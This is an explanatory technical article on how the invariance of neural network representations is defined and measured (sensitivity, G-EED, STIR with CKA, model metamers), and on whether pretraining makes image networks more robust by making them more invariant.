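# Invariance of learned representations as a measure of neural network robustness, and how pretraining affects it

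## Robustness, representations and invariance

A neural network is robust to the extent that its outputs stay correct when its inputs differ from its training data, as with a photograph taken in fog or an image that an attacker has altered. Researchers mostly measure robustness as accuracy on such inputs. Since at least 2009, some have also measured how much a network's internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, change when the input changes in a way that should not matter. The less these representations change, the more invariant the network is to that change in the input. The measure is especially useful for pretrained networks, which are trained on a large, general dataset before being adapted to a specific task. Many researchers report that more pretraining makes networks more robust, and a common explanation is that it makes them more invariant.

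### A network in two parts

A network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats takes in each picture as a grid of pixel values. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces one score for "dog" and one for "cat". *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) splits a network just before its last layer. In a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, everything before the last layer is the feature extractor, and the last layer is the classifier. The feature extractor turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the picture's representation, and passes it to the classifier. The numbers in the list are also called features. Every layer has its own representation, but work on adapting networks mostly uses the one just before the classifier.

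Separating the feature extractor from the classifier matters because the two are often trained on different data. In pretraining, a company might train the whole network on millions of assorted images, perhaps without any labels. Someone who wants to tell dogs from cats then replaces the old classifier with a new one (the "head") and trains on a few thousand pictures of pets. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual ways of doing this. If the network's output is v·g(x), where g is the feature extractor and v the weights of the head, fine-tuning starts from the pretrained g and adjusts both g and v, while linear probing freezes g and trains only v. Either can give higher accuracy than training from scratch. For example, Kumar and colleagues report that a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10,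 a set of small pictures in ten classes, rose from 94% to 98% when it started from pretraining on unlabelled photographs.

A linear probe can also be used to measure what features encode. If a linear classifier can separate dogs from cats using frozen features, the features already hold that distinction in a simple form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the probe for this purpose, and in its experiments the classes became steadily easier to separate with each deeper layer. Because a probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, it shows what pretraining alone contributed. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) froze their feature extractors because further training would have changed the invariance they wanted to study.

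### Kinds of robustness

The terrier's photograph can go wrong in several ways, and researchers use the word "robustness" for all of them.

Corruptions are image defects such as snow across the lens, blur from camera shake, or blocky artefacts from heavy compression. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of ImageNet, the field's main collection of labelled photographs. Corruption robustness is the average probability, over corruptions c and images x, that the network f still gives the right label y, or E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)].

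An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker picks because it makes a particular network err. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as a worst case rather than an average, the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all changes δ smaller than some budget b.

Images can also differ from the training data without anyone editing them, as when a photograph from another source shows a terrier at an odd angle in a cluttered kitchen. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls this a natural distribution shift and uses the term only for test sets of unmodified images. These shifts can cause large drops in accuracy. Kumar and colleagues describe a pretrained ResNet-50 that, after fine-tuning, scored 98% on CIFAR-10 but 82% on STL, another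 set of everyday object pictures. Shifted images are not always harder in themselves. When researchers repeated the original procedure to build a new ImageNet test set, networks were less accurate on the new version, while people did about equally well on both.

A network can be robust to one kind of change and not to another, so calling it robust means little without specifying the change. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as corruptions and attacks, often gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. The audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images with captions, and a variant designed for robustness. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, the robust variant scored 34.17%, below ordinary CLIP. Models that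 also take text can fail when a user rewords the question, and according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), current benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically.

### Invariance and equivariance

Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined perturbation robustness, the probability that a network gives a slightly altered picture the same label as the original, P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)), where ε is the alteration. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so a network that calls the terrier a cat in every frame of a slowly tilting video gets a perfect score. This is invariance of the output. Applying the same test one step earlier, to the list of 2,048 numbers, gives invariance of the representation.

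Speicher and colleagues state the definition exactly. Let t be a transformation of the input, such as a rotation by ten degrees. A feature extractor g is invariant to t if

g(t(x)) = g(x) for every input x,

and it is invariant to a set T of transformations if this holds for every t in T. If T contains all rotations up to 15 degrees, then the upright terrier and the tilted terrier must produce the same 2,048 numbers, and so must every other picture and its tilted copy. Ordinary trained networks do not meet so strict a condition, so researchers measure how far a network falls short of it.

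The definition always refers to some T and covers every input, which is easy to forget when a test uses only a few. *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) tested two trained networks on rotated photographs and found that confidence in the right class mostly fell sharply but stayed constant for oranges. An orange looks much the same at any rotation, so that result reflects the fruit at least as much as the network.

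Some useful features should change with the input. Kvinge and colleagues explain this property, called equivariance, with the task of drawing a box around a terrier, where the box should rotate when the photograph does. A network g is equivariant to a transformation t if g(t(x)) = t′(g(x)), where t′ is the corresponding change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing. The dog-or-cat classifier should be invariant to rotation, so a feature extractor that discarded all information about orientation would suit it but cripple the box-drawing network. This is a problem for pretrained extractors, whose eventual task may be unknown.

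### Why look at the representation

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, point out that existing measures of robustness to attacks, corruptions and shifted data all try to measure whether a network's learned representations stay unchanged under changes that should not matter. They note that in nearly all this work a person decides which changes should not matter. Blur, for example, counts as irrelevant because people still recognise a blurred terrier. They call whoever or whatever decides this the reference model, and they suggest that another network could fill the role.

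Testing the representation directly also requires no labels, only images and their altered copies. It can be done before anyone has chosen the final task, which suits pretrained feature extractors. Kvinge and colleagues prove that if the feature extractor is exactly invariant to a group of transformations, so is the whole network, whatever classifier is used with it. In that case, a test on images of dogs and cats would also cover images of vans and teapots.

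Accuracy can also miss changes in the representation entirely. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026), the classifier uses only one part of an enlarged representation. Its predictions and scores stay identical, while the measured invariance of the whole representation changes by a statistically clear margin. A new head later trained on all of those features would inherit the difference. The example is also a reason for caution, because an invariance score can change without any effect on the task at hand. Nanda and colleagues regard high invariance as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and even its necessity is open to dispute.

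Researchers wanted invariant features long before the current wave of pretraining. The neocognitron of the early 1980s and later convolutional networks alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that pooled neighbouring responses, which built in some tolerance to small shifts. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a more striking invariance in the human brain, where some neurons responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry from different angles and also to her written name.

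*Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) was an early attempt to test learned features directly for invariance. Networks were learning features from unlabelled images, and it was hard to judge those features except by putting them into a classifier, which took a lot of computation and gave little guidance on how to improve any particular layer. The paper instead proposed testing the features themselves, using synthetic gratings and video of natural scenes in which the view shifted or turned. Its measure required units to be selective as well as invariant, because a unit that responds to everything is perfectly invariant but useless. A unit that detects terriers, for example, should keep responding as a terrier turns and not respond when there is no terrier. Stacked autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input, became only modestly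 more invariant with depth, while networks with built-in pooling gained far more. In one such network, the score for three-dimensional rotation rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second.

Invariance does not always increase with depth. Bunne and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in which invariance to rotations, flips and rescaling peaked in the middle layers of image networks.

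### Effective robustness

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary test images tend to be more accurate on shifted ones too, so a comparison must account for this before crediting pretraining with making a network more robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while A's drops only 5.

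Their remedy is to ask how a model compares with others of the same ordinary accuracy. They plotted 78 standard ImageNet models, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and found that the points lie close to a line once the axes are suitably rescaled. The line gives a baseline β, the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model f achieves beyond that:

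ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f).

If the trend predicts 55% on the shifted photographs and the dog-and-cat network scores 60%, its effective robustness is 5 points. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) describes models with more than one point of effective robustness as exceedingly rare.

A change in training can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, because effective robustness is measured against the shifted accuracy predicted from the model's ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the gain or loss in shifted accuracy from a change in training. On one set of video frames, models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness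 for the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points.

### The claim about pretraining

Taori and colleagues found that training on more diverse data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, though it did not always work. Others have since reported similar gains. On *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on changes such as gradually thickening snow, pretraining on more labelled data helped, and pretraining without labels, followed by fine-tuning, helped more. In its survey of earlier work, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) reports that pretraining helps against adversarial examples and mislabelled training data, among other benefits. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses the hope that larger pretraining runs, with some safety training afterwards, will make language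 models much harder to manipulate.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues found in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that larger pretraining sets reduced errors on shifted data. They explained this by saying that the networks became "more invariant" to an object's location, size and rotation. However, they measured only accuracy, which became more uniform across positions, sizes and angles as the pretraining set grew, and did not compare representations.

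The common statement that larger or richer pretraining yields more robust feature extractors contains two claims. The robustness claim is that more pretraining raises robustness beyond what higher ordinary accuracy would predict. The invariance claim is that it does so by making the representation more invariant. The robustness claim can hold while the invariance claim fails. If the pretraining data included thousands of terriers in snow, the network may label snowy terriers correctly without representing them anything like terriers on lawns. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems found something similar in CLIP. They separated natural photographs from sketches in a huge web collection and showed that much of the model's apparent ability to generalise came from training examples of the same type as the test images. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness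 to Transformations Across Categories*, raise a related possibility, that some parts of a network specialise in transformed images and others in untransformed ones. Such a network could recognise a terrier equally accurately at every angle even though its representation changed with the angle.

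## How the invariance of a representation is measured

To measure how far a trained network falls short of exact invariance, a researcher runs a picture and a tilted copy through the feature extractor, measures the distance between the two representations, and averages that distance over many pictures. The distance is usually Euclidean. For a ResNet-50, that is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at the representation's 2,048 positions.

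Researchers divide the average by the average distance between random pairs of pictures, because the same distance can be a small shift in one network and a large one in another. If the upright terrier and the tilted terrier lie 2 apart, the shift is small when two unrelated pictures lie 10 apart on average, and large when they lie 2 apart. In the first case the sensitivity is 2/10 = 0.2, which means that tilting the picture moves the representation a fifth as far as swapping it for another picture would. The ratio also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation shrinks tenfold, both distances shrink tenfold too, and the sensitivity is still 0.2.

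Kvinge and colleagues explain why that scale is arbitrary. If all the features are multiplied by some number c and the classifier's weights are divided by c, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the raw distance between the two terriers changes by a factor of c. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives an example from real image networks, using the Procrustes distance to measure how far their features drift when the networks undergo a certain transformation. The raw distances are 632 for GoogLeNet, 777 for ResNet-152 and 1,471 for DenseNet-121, so DenseNet's features seem to have moved about twice as far as the others. Divided by the largest value the distance could take in each network, they are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.29.

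### Sensitivity

Speicher and colleagues turn the recipe into a formula:

sens(g | T, O) = (1/C) · E[‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖]

Here g is the feature extractor, T a set of transformations, O a set of objects and ‖·‖ the Euclidean length. Each pair of images shows the same object on the same background, with one transformation from T applied to the object in x₁ and another to the object in x₂. For example, x₁ might show the terrier tilted by 5 degrees in front of a lake, and x₂ the same terrier tilted by 12 degrees in front of the same lake. E is the average over such pairs. C is the average distance between the representations of two images drawn without any restriction, which usually show different objects in different places. Each average is estimated from 10,000 pairs. A score of 0 means exact invariance, and a score of 1 means that the transformation changes the representation as much as switching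 to an unrestricted choice of image does.

Speicher and colleagues built their own images because ordinary photo collections don't record how objects are transformed. CIFAR-10, for example, contains thousands of cats but doesn't record how far one is turned relative to another. Real photographs also mix transformations with other differences, as when all the huskies stand on snow. The researchers combined 61 cut-out photographs of objects with 867 nature scenes and 18 types of transformation, including rotation, hue changes and blur, so that the two images in a pair differ only in the transformation.

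They trained a separate network for each of the 18 transformations and then tested each network on all of them. The average sensitivity was 0.14 to the transformation a network had trained on and 0.40 to the others. Networks that had trained only on untransformed objects scored 0.39, so training on one transformation did not make networks less sensitive to the others in general. Even the networks trained without transformations scored well below 1, because the two images in a pair share an object and a background, and most networks will place them closer together than two random images. A sensitivity of 0.4 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned an invariance. It has to be compared with the score of a network trained without the transformation.

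### Deviation from the average copy

Kvinge and colleagues use a slightly different recipe, which they call the empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED. The G stands for a group, a set of transformations that one can chain together and undo without leaving the set. Their main example is the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. For the terrier, they would make all eight rotated copies, compute eight representations, average these into one central point, and measure how far each copy lies from the centre. In symbols, with ḡ(x) for the average of g(t(x)) over all t in G, the deviation of the features is

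E_latent(g, G) = (1/M) · (1/(|D|·|G|)) · Σ_x Σ_t m(g(t(x)), ḡ(x)).

D is the set of test images, |D| and |G| are the numbers of images and transformations, and m is a distance the researcher chooses. M serves the same purpose as C above and is the average of m between the representations of different images. A lower deviation means more invariance. "Latent" refers to the latent space, the space in which the representations lie. The experiments used 50 images for the main average and 200 for M, and using more test images made little difference to the deviation.

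The score and sensitivity are on different scales, even when both use Euclidean distance. For example, a group might have two transformations, leaving the image unchanged and flipping it left to right. If the representations of the terrier and its mirror image are 2 apart, each is 1 from their midpoint. If unrelated images are 10 apart, the deviation is therefore 0.1, whereas using the distance between the pair would give 0.2.

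A second form of the measure looks at the outputs instead of the features. The last step of most classifiers is the softmax, which turns the raw scores for "dog", "cat" and so on into probabilities that add up to 1. With f for the whole network and f̄(x) for its average output over the transformed copies, the softmax form is

E_softmax(f, G) = (1/(|D|·|G|)) · Σ_x Σ_t KL(f(t(x)), f̄(x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *SEIS* (2026) describes a related score of a model's outputs, Effective Invariance, which weights a prediction's stability by its confidence.

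It makes sense to measure the invariance of both the features and the outputs, because a network can have invariant outputs without invariant features. Kvinge and colleagues give an example in which the input is two numbers, x and y, and the transformation swaps them. A feature extractor that returns (2x, y) is not invariant to the swap. But if the classifier adds the first feature to twice the second and divides by four, it cancels out the unequal scaling, and the network returns (x + y)/2, which is invariant.

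The measure also has a version for intermediate layers, which tests whether rotating the image rotates a layer's activations in the same way. When ordinary convolutional networks were trained on randomly rotated handwritten digits to over 98% accuracy, their intermediate layers became no more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the start. The features just before the classifier did become more invariant. Ordinary networks therefore seem to acquire rotation invariance mostly in their last layers, while networks with equivariant layers have it built in layer by layer.

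### Where the scores disagree

In the same experiments, Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary networks trained on rotated digits, networks with built-in rotation-equivariant layers trained on the same digits, and untrained ordinary networks with random weights. The untrained networks were by far the least invariant when measured by their features, but by far the most invariant when measured by their softmax outputs. By the softmax measure, the equivariant networks came second and the trained ordinary networks last.

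The likely reason is that an untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the input. An upright seven, a rotated seven and a shoe would all get much the same spread of probabilities over the digits. The softmax score has no M to correct for this. Dividing by the typical difference between the outputs for unrelated images would remove most of the untrained network's advantage, because that difference would be tiny too. A low softmax deviation can therefore mean either that a network has learned to disregard rotation or that it hardly responds to its input. Accuracy helps to distinguish the two, but measuring it requires labels.

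The results also depended on the choice of distance. Cosine similarity, the main alternative to Euclidean distance, is the cosine of the angle between two representations and doesn't depend on their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the feature version of the measure, the equivariant networks were more invariant than the ordinary ones by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity. Equivariant networks have rotation built into them, so one would expect them to be more invariant to rotation by any sensible measure.

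Kvinge and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that the equivariant layers have to match exactly, including in magnitude, and cosine similarity gives no credit for magnitude. The other has more support in their data. When they left out the division by M, the equivariant networks came out ahead by cosine similarity as well. So the equivariant networks did hold the rotated copies of a digit closer together, but the ordinary networks spread different digits further apart, and dividing by M rewarded them for it. Some made-up numbers show how. Suppose network A gives rotated copies of an image a cosine of 0.95 and unrelated images 0.50, while network B gives 0.90 and 0.30. A holds the copies together more tightly, but the ratio is 1.9 for A and 3.0 for B, so B counts as more invariant. (The ratio also becomes erratic when unrelated images have a cosine near zero, since then it divides by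 almost nothing.)

Which ranking is right depends on the use. The normalised score suits someone searching an archive for the nearest match to a photograph, who cares whether the tilted copy is closer than other pictures are. The score alone cannot show whether pretraining makes features more invariant in the strict sense of the definition, because pretraining could lower it either by pulling transformed copies together, which is invariance in that sense, or by pushing unrelated images apart, which is not. Reporting both distances along with their ratio would show which had happened. Kvinge and colleagues also found that the distance they chose affected whether pretrained networks counted as more or less invariant than others.

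Dividing by C or M cancels a stretch only if it is the same in every direction, so some arbitrary choices remain. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applies an invertible matrix D to the features, so that h becomes Dh, and replaces the classifier's weights W with WD⁻¹, which leaves every prediction unchanged. In its tests, which started with a small network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine similarities between representations changed substantially. Ratios of Euclidean distances have the same weakness. For example, in a representation with two numbers, tilting the picture might change the first number by 1 and the second not at all, while unrelated pictures differ by 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The sensitivity is then about 0.10. Multiplying the first number by 10 and dividing its classifier weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged,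 but the tilt now moves the representation by 10, unrelated pictures lie about 14 apart, and the sensitivity is 0.71.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which surveys distances, also concludes that none is best for every purpose and recommends combining several. Cosine similarity is unchanged by rotations of the feature space and uniform rescaling, while Euclidean distance is unchanged by rotations and shifts. A difference in invariance between pretrained networks is weak evidence if it appears under only one distance.

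Kvinge and colleagues also tested whether invariance learned on one kind of image carries over to others. They measured the digit-trained networks on noisy, blurred and colour-inverted digits, on handwritten characters from another collection and on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. On these images, the features of the trained ordinary networks were still far more invariant than those of untrained ones, and the equivariant networks were only slightly ahead of the trained ordinary ones. Some of the learned invariance therefore generalised, though Kvinge and colleagues call the effect mild and warn that apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images, such as the photographs, may be mere insensitivity. They recomputed M on each unfamiliar dataset because someone who uses a frozen network on new data would be working with the distances in that data. With the M from the digits, a network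 that squeezed all unfamiliar images into a small region would have looked more invariant.

### Invariance of single activations

Sensitivity and G-EED each give one number for a whole layer, whereas *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) scores each activation separately. An activation's values form a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The variance along a row measures how much the activation changes when the same image is transformed, and the variance down a column measures how much it changes from image to image. The score is the average row variance divided by the average column variance. It is 0 if the activation is exactly invariant, and 1 if transforming an image changes the activation as much as switching to another image does.

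The result is a map of where in a network the invariance is. An activation that never responds to anything has zero variance in both directions, and Quiroga and colleagues set its score to 1 so that it isn't counted as invariant. For activations that respond only to some classes of object, they offer a version based on distances between pairs, because variance describes such uneven responses poorly. Because variances are squares, a score of 0.04 corresponds to a ratio of 0.2 between standard deviations. They stress that no theory of approximate invariance explains what a value such as 0.5 implies for a network's behaviour.

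*SEIS* argues that any such measure can miss information carried jointly by many activations. A representation might encode the angle of the terrier in the relation between hundreds of activations, none of which is very informative alone. *SEIS* proposes comparing whole subspaces of a layer's activations, and separating information the layer has lost from information it has only moved around.

### Another network as the reference

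All of these measures test only transformations that researchers choose in advance, so they could miss an invariance that nobody thought to test. G-EED also requires the transformations to form a group. Kvinge and colleagues note that this rules out changes of background, which have no known group structure, and changes of scale, which don't form a group.

Nanda and colleagues' measure, STIR (similarity through inverted representations), tests whether a target network m₂ is invariant to the same changes as a reference network m₁. It does not require a list of transformations to test.

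1. Take an image x, such as the terrier, and compute its representation m₁(x).
2. Start a second image x′ from random pixels, and compute m₁(x′).
3. Adjust the pixels of x′ by gradient descent, a little at a time, so as to reduce the distance ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖. The weights of m₁ stay fixed.
4. Stop when the two representations are almost equal. The reference network now has practically the same representation for the terrier and for x′, whatever x′ looks like.
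5. Do this for a whole batch of images X, which gives a matching batch X′.
6. Put X and X′ through the target network and compare its two batches of representations.

If the target is invariant to everything that the reference is invariant to, its representations of X and X′ will agree.

The comparison in the last step uses linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Simon Kornblith and three co-authors. They introduced it for comparing different networks, for example to find out whether two networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random starting weights. Let Y and Z be two batches of representations of the same n images, with one row per image. CKA first computes the tables K = YYᵀ and L = ZZᵀ, each with n rows and n columns, whose entries say how similar every pair of images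 is within one batch. If the images are a terrier, a spaniel and a van, both tables will probably have a large entry for terrier and spaniel and small ones for the pairs with the van. CKA then centres each table, which removes the effect of any constant added to all the representations, and computes

CKA(Y, Z) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC(K, L) is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two batches have the same pattern of similarities.

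Because CKA compares tables of similarities, its value doesn't change when the feature space is rotated or all features are multiplied by a constant, but it can change when some directions are stretched more than others. This makes it suitable for comparing two networks, which may arrange the same information differently. In STIR, however, CKA would be exactly 1 if every image in X′ produced the target's representation of the original image plus the same nonzero offset, even though every representation had changed. STIR therefore measures whether the similarities among images are preserved, which is a looser requirement than g(t(x)) = g(x).

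Nanda and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller relatives of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarially perturbed images correctly. The two networks in each pair started from different random weights. The table gives the scores for the layer before the classifier, averaged over five runs with 1,000 images. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two choices of reference.

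| Networks compared | CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| Ordinary reference, adversarially trained target | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 |
| Adversarially trained reference, ordinary target | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 |

The CKA column compares the two networks on test pictures, without constructing matching inputs. By CKA, two ordinary networks are almost identical, and slightly more alike than two adversarially trained ones. By STIR, the adversarially trained pair is much more alike. The two ordinary networks arrange CIFAR-10 pictures in nearly the same way, but many inputs that have nearly the same representation in one have different representations in the other. According to Nanda and colleagues, the difference is causal. CKA between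 networks uses only a fixed set of observations, whereas invariance concerns what happens when somebody intervenes on the input, which observations alone cannot determine.

The networks' predictions were consistent with the STIR scores. On images constructed to match one adversarially trained network, the other adversarially trained network predicted the same label about 90% of the time. The two ordinary networks agreed on 52% or 35% of the images, depending on which network the images were constructed to match.

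### Why the direction matters

A measure of shared invariance needs a reference network and a target network, because exchanging the two can change the score. For example, a network that gives the same representation for every input is invariant to everything, so it shares all the invariances of any other network. A working network lacks many of the constant network's invariances, since it distinguishes a picture of a terrier from noise and the constant network does not.

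In the mixed pairs, the score was 0.405 with the ordinary network as the reference and 0.509 with the adversarially trained one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are invariant to some changes that ought to matter, and that adversarial training removes these bad invariances. Inputs constructed to match in an ordinary network can therefore differ in ways that an adversarially trained network responds to. The label agreement between the two networks fits this explanation. It was 14% on inputs that matched in the ordinary network, not much better than guessing among ten classes, and 56% on inputs that matched in the adversarially trained network.

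To check that the direction tracks robustness, they added a third network with a weaker form of adversarial training. The three networks classified 51.5%, 34.6% and 0% of attacked images correctly. In all three pairs, STIR was higher when the more robust network was the reference. For the two adversarially trained networks, it was 0.93 with the more robust one as the reference and 0.86 with the other. This is encouraging for a measure that uses no labels, but it rests on three networks trained on one small dataset, and they tested only adversarial robustness.

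Networks can be about equally robust to the same attacks and still have rather different invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with three variants of adversarial training, and the networks reached similar accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Most pairs trained with different variants had shared invariance scores of only around 0.5, whereas two networks trained with the same variant score above 0.9. The scores were much higher with another architecture, VGG-16, so shared invariance also depends on the design of the network.

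Ordinary networks shared more invariances with each other in their early layers than in their late ones, while adversarially trained networks shared about the same amount in every layer. Networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) shared more with each other than with networks without them. When the researchers retrained a network with 5,000 more images at each step, up to 45,000, successive versions shared more and more invariances until the gains levelled off. More data therefore made the invariances more stable, though not necessarily closer to the ones people would want. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses STIR to compare a single network before and after further training, separating the invariances lost from those gained.

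### People as the judge

STIR requires a researcher to read out the representations of both networks, so it cannot compare a network with a person. People can instead judge inputs constructed with the network as the reference. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used this approach on a large scale in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Feather and colleagues call an input a model metamer if it produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network.

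They made metamers much as STIR does, by starting from white noise and adjusting it by gradient descent. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original far better than the activations of random pairs match each other, and only if the network gave both the same label. People then sorted each metamer into one of 16 categories, such as "dog". They were asked to recognise the metamer, and it didn't have to look identical to the original, because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to the task. If people shared the network's invariances, they should recognise the metamers of terriers as dogs.

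People recognized metamers made from early layers. For late layers, recognition fell to nearly chance in all of the standard image networks, and many of the metamers looked like noise. This happened both with five networks trained on ImageNet and, in a second experiment, with five more that had been pretrained on larger datasets. Two speech networks showed the same pattern when listeners had to pick the word they heard from 793 options. People did no better with metamers from networks trained without labels, although that training explicitly rewards invariance to cropping and similar changes.

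Pretraining on more data may well make features more invariant to tilts and blurs, but in these networks it did not remove a large set of invariances that no person shares. Sensitivity and G-EED would miss these invariances because they test a list of chosen transformations, and nobody would think to include changing a picture of a terrier into a particular patch of noise.

Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable, though never as recognisable as natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not make them more recognisable. Across 26 image networks, adversarial robustness and the recognisability of metamers from late layers had a correlation of 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically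 significant. Recognisability had a slightly negative, non-significant correlation with robustness to corrupted and unusual images, which larger training sets are known to improve. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that robustness is what makes invariances human-like.

Feather and colleagues explain this in terms of which set of inputs contains the other. A network is robust to attacks on the terrier's photograph if it classifies as a terrier every image that people cannot distinguish from the photograph. It passes the metamer test if people recognize a dog in every image that its representation does not distinguish from the photograph. Neither implies the other. The two tests differ in the same way as the two directions of STIR, with a person in place of one of the models. Robustness tests detect invariances that people have and the network lacks, and the metamer test detects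 the reverse.

Invariance to rotation peaked in the middle layers of some image networks. This is possible because the invariance was approximate, and later layers can amplify a small difference between two representations. Exact invariance at one layer would carry through to all later ones.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to other networks as well as to people. Across networks and layers, metamers that other networks recognised more often were also recognised more often by people. They conclude that much of the mismatch with people comes from quirks of individual networks, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) concludes from that work that other networks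 can judge metamers about as well as people can, which makes the test far cheaper. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs instead of images, and *MAME* uses feedback from human viewers to guide the search for metamers.

The test can show that a network has the wrong invariances, but passing it does not show that the network has the right ones. A network that returned its input unchanged would have no useful invariance, yet it would pass because its only metamers would be exact copies of the input, which people would recognise.

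### How the matching inputs are found

For any image there is a huge set of other inputs with nearly the same representation, and the search returns only one of them at a time. Which one it returns affects the verdict. The last column of the STIR table shows an extreme case. Nanda and colleagues changed the search so that it looks for an x′ that matches x in the reference network and lies as far as possible from x in the target, by minimising

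‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖.

With these worst-case inputs, every score falls below 0.1, even for the two adversarially trained networks, which shared almost all their invariances under the ordinary search. The worst-case score therefore can't rank networks, but it does show that a high ordinary score describes only the inputs the search tends to reach. An attacker could choose other inputs, about which the ordinary score guarantees nothing.

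They measured how hard such inputs are to produce by starting from a real image and recording how much the pixels had to change before the representation moved far in one network and hardly at all in the other. The average change was about 8.6 for two ordinary networks and 16 to 17 for two adversarially trained ones, so the pair with the higher STIR also needed a larger change.

The search method matters as much when people judge the images. Some earlier studies had found that the late layers of ordinary networks share no invariances with people, while others had produced pleasing images from the same kind of layer. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) traced this disagreement to an extra term that some researchers add to the search. They compared a plain search without the term to two versions with it. The "human-leaning"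 version favours smooth images without fine-grained noise, which makes the results look more natural. Their own adversarial version favours images that look as different from the original as possible. They measured alignment with people as the share of constructed images that are closer to the original than to the noise from which the search started.

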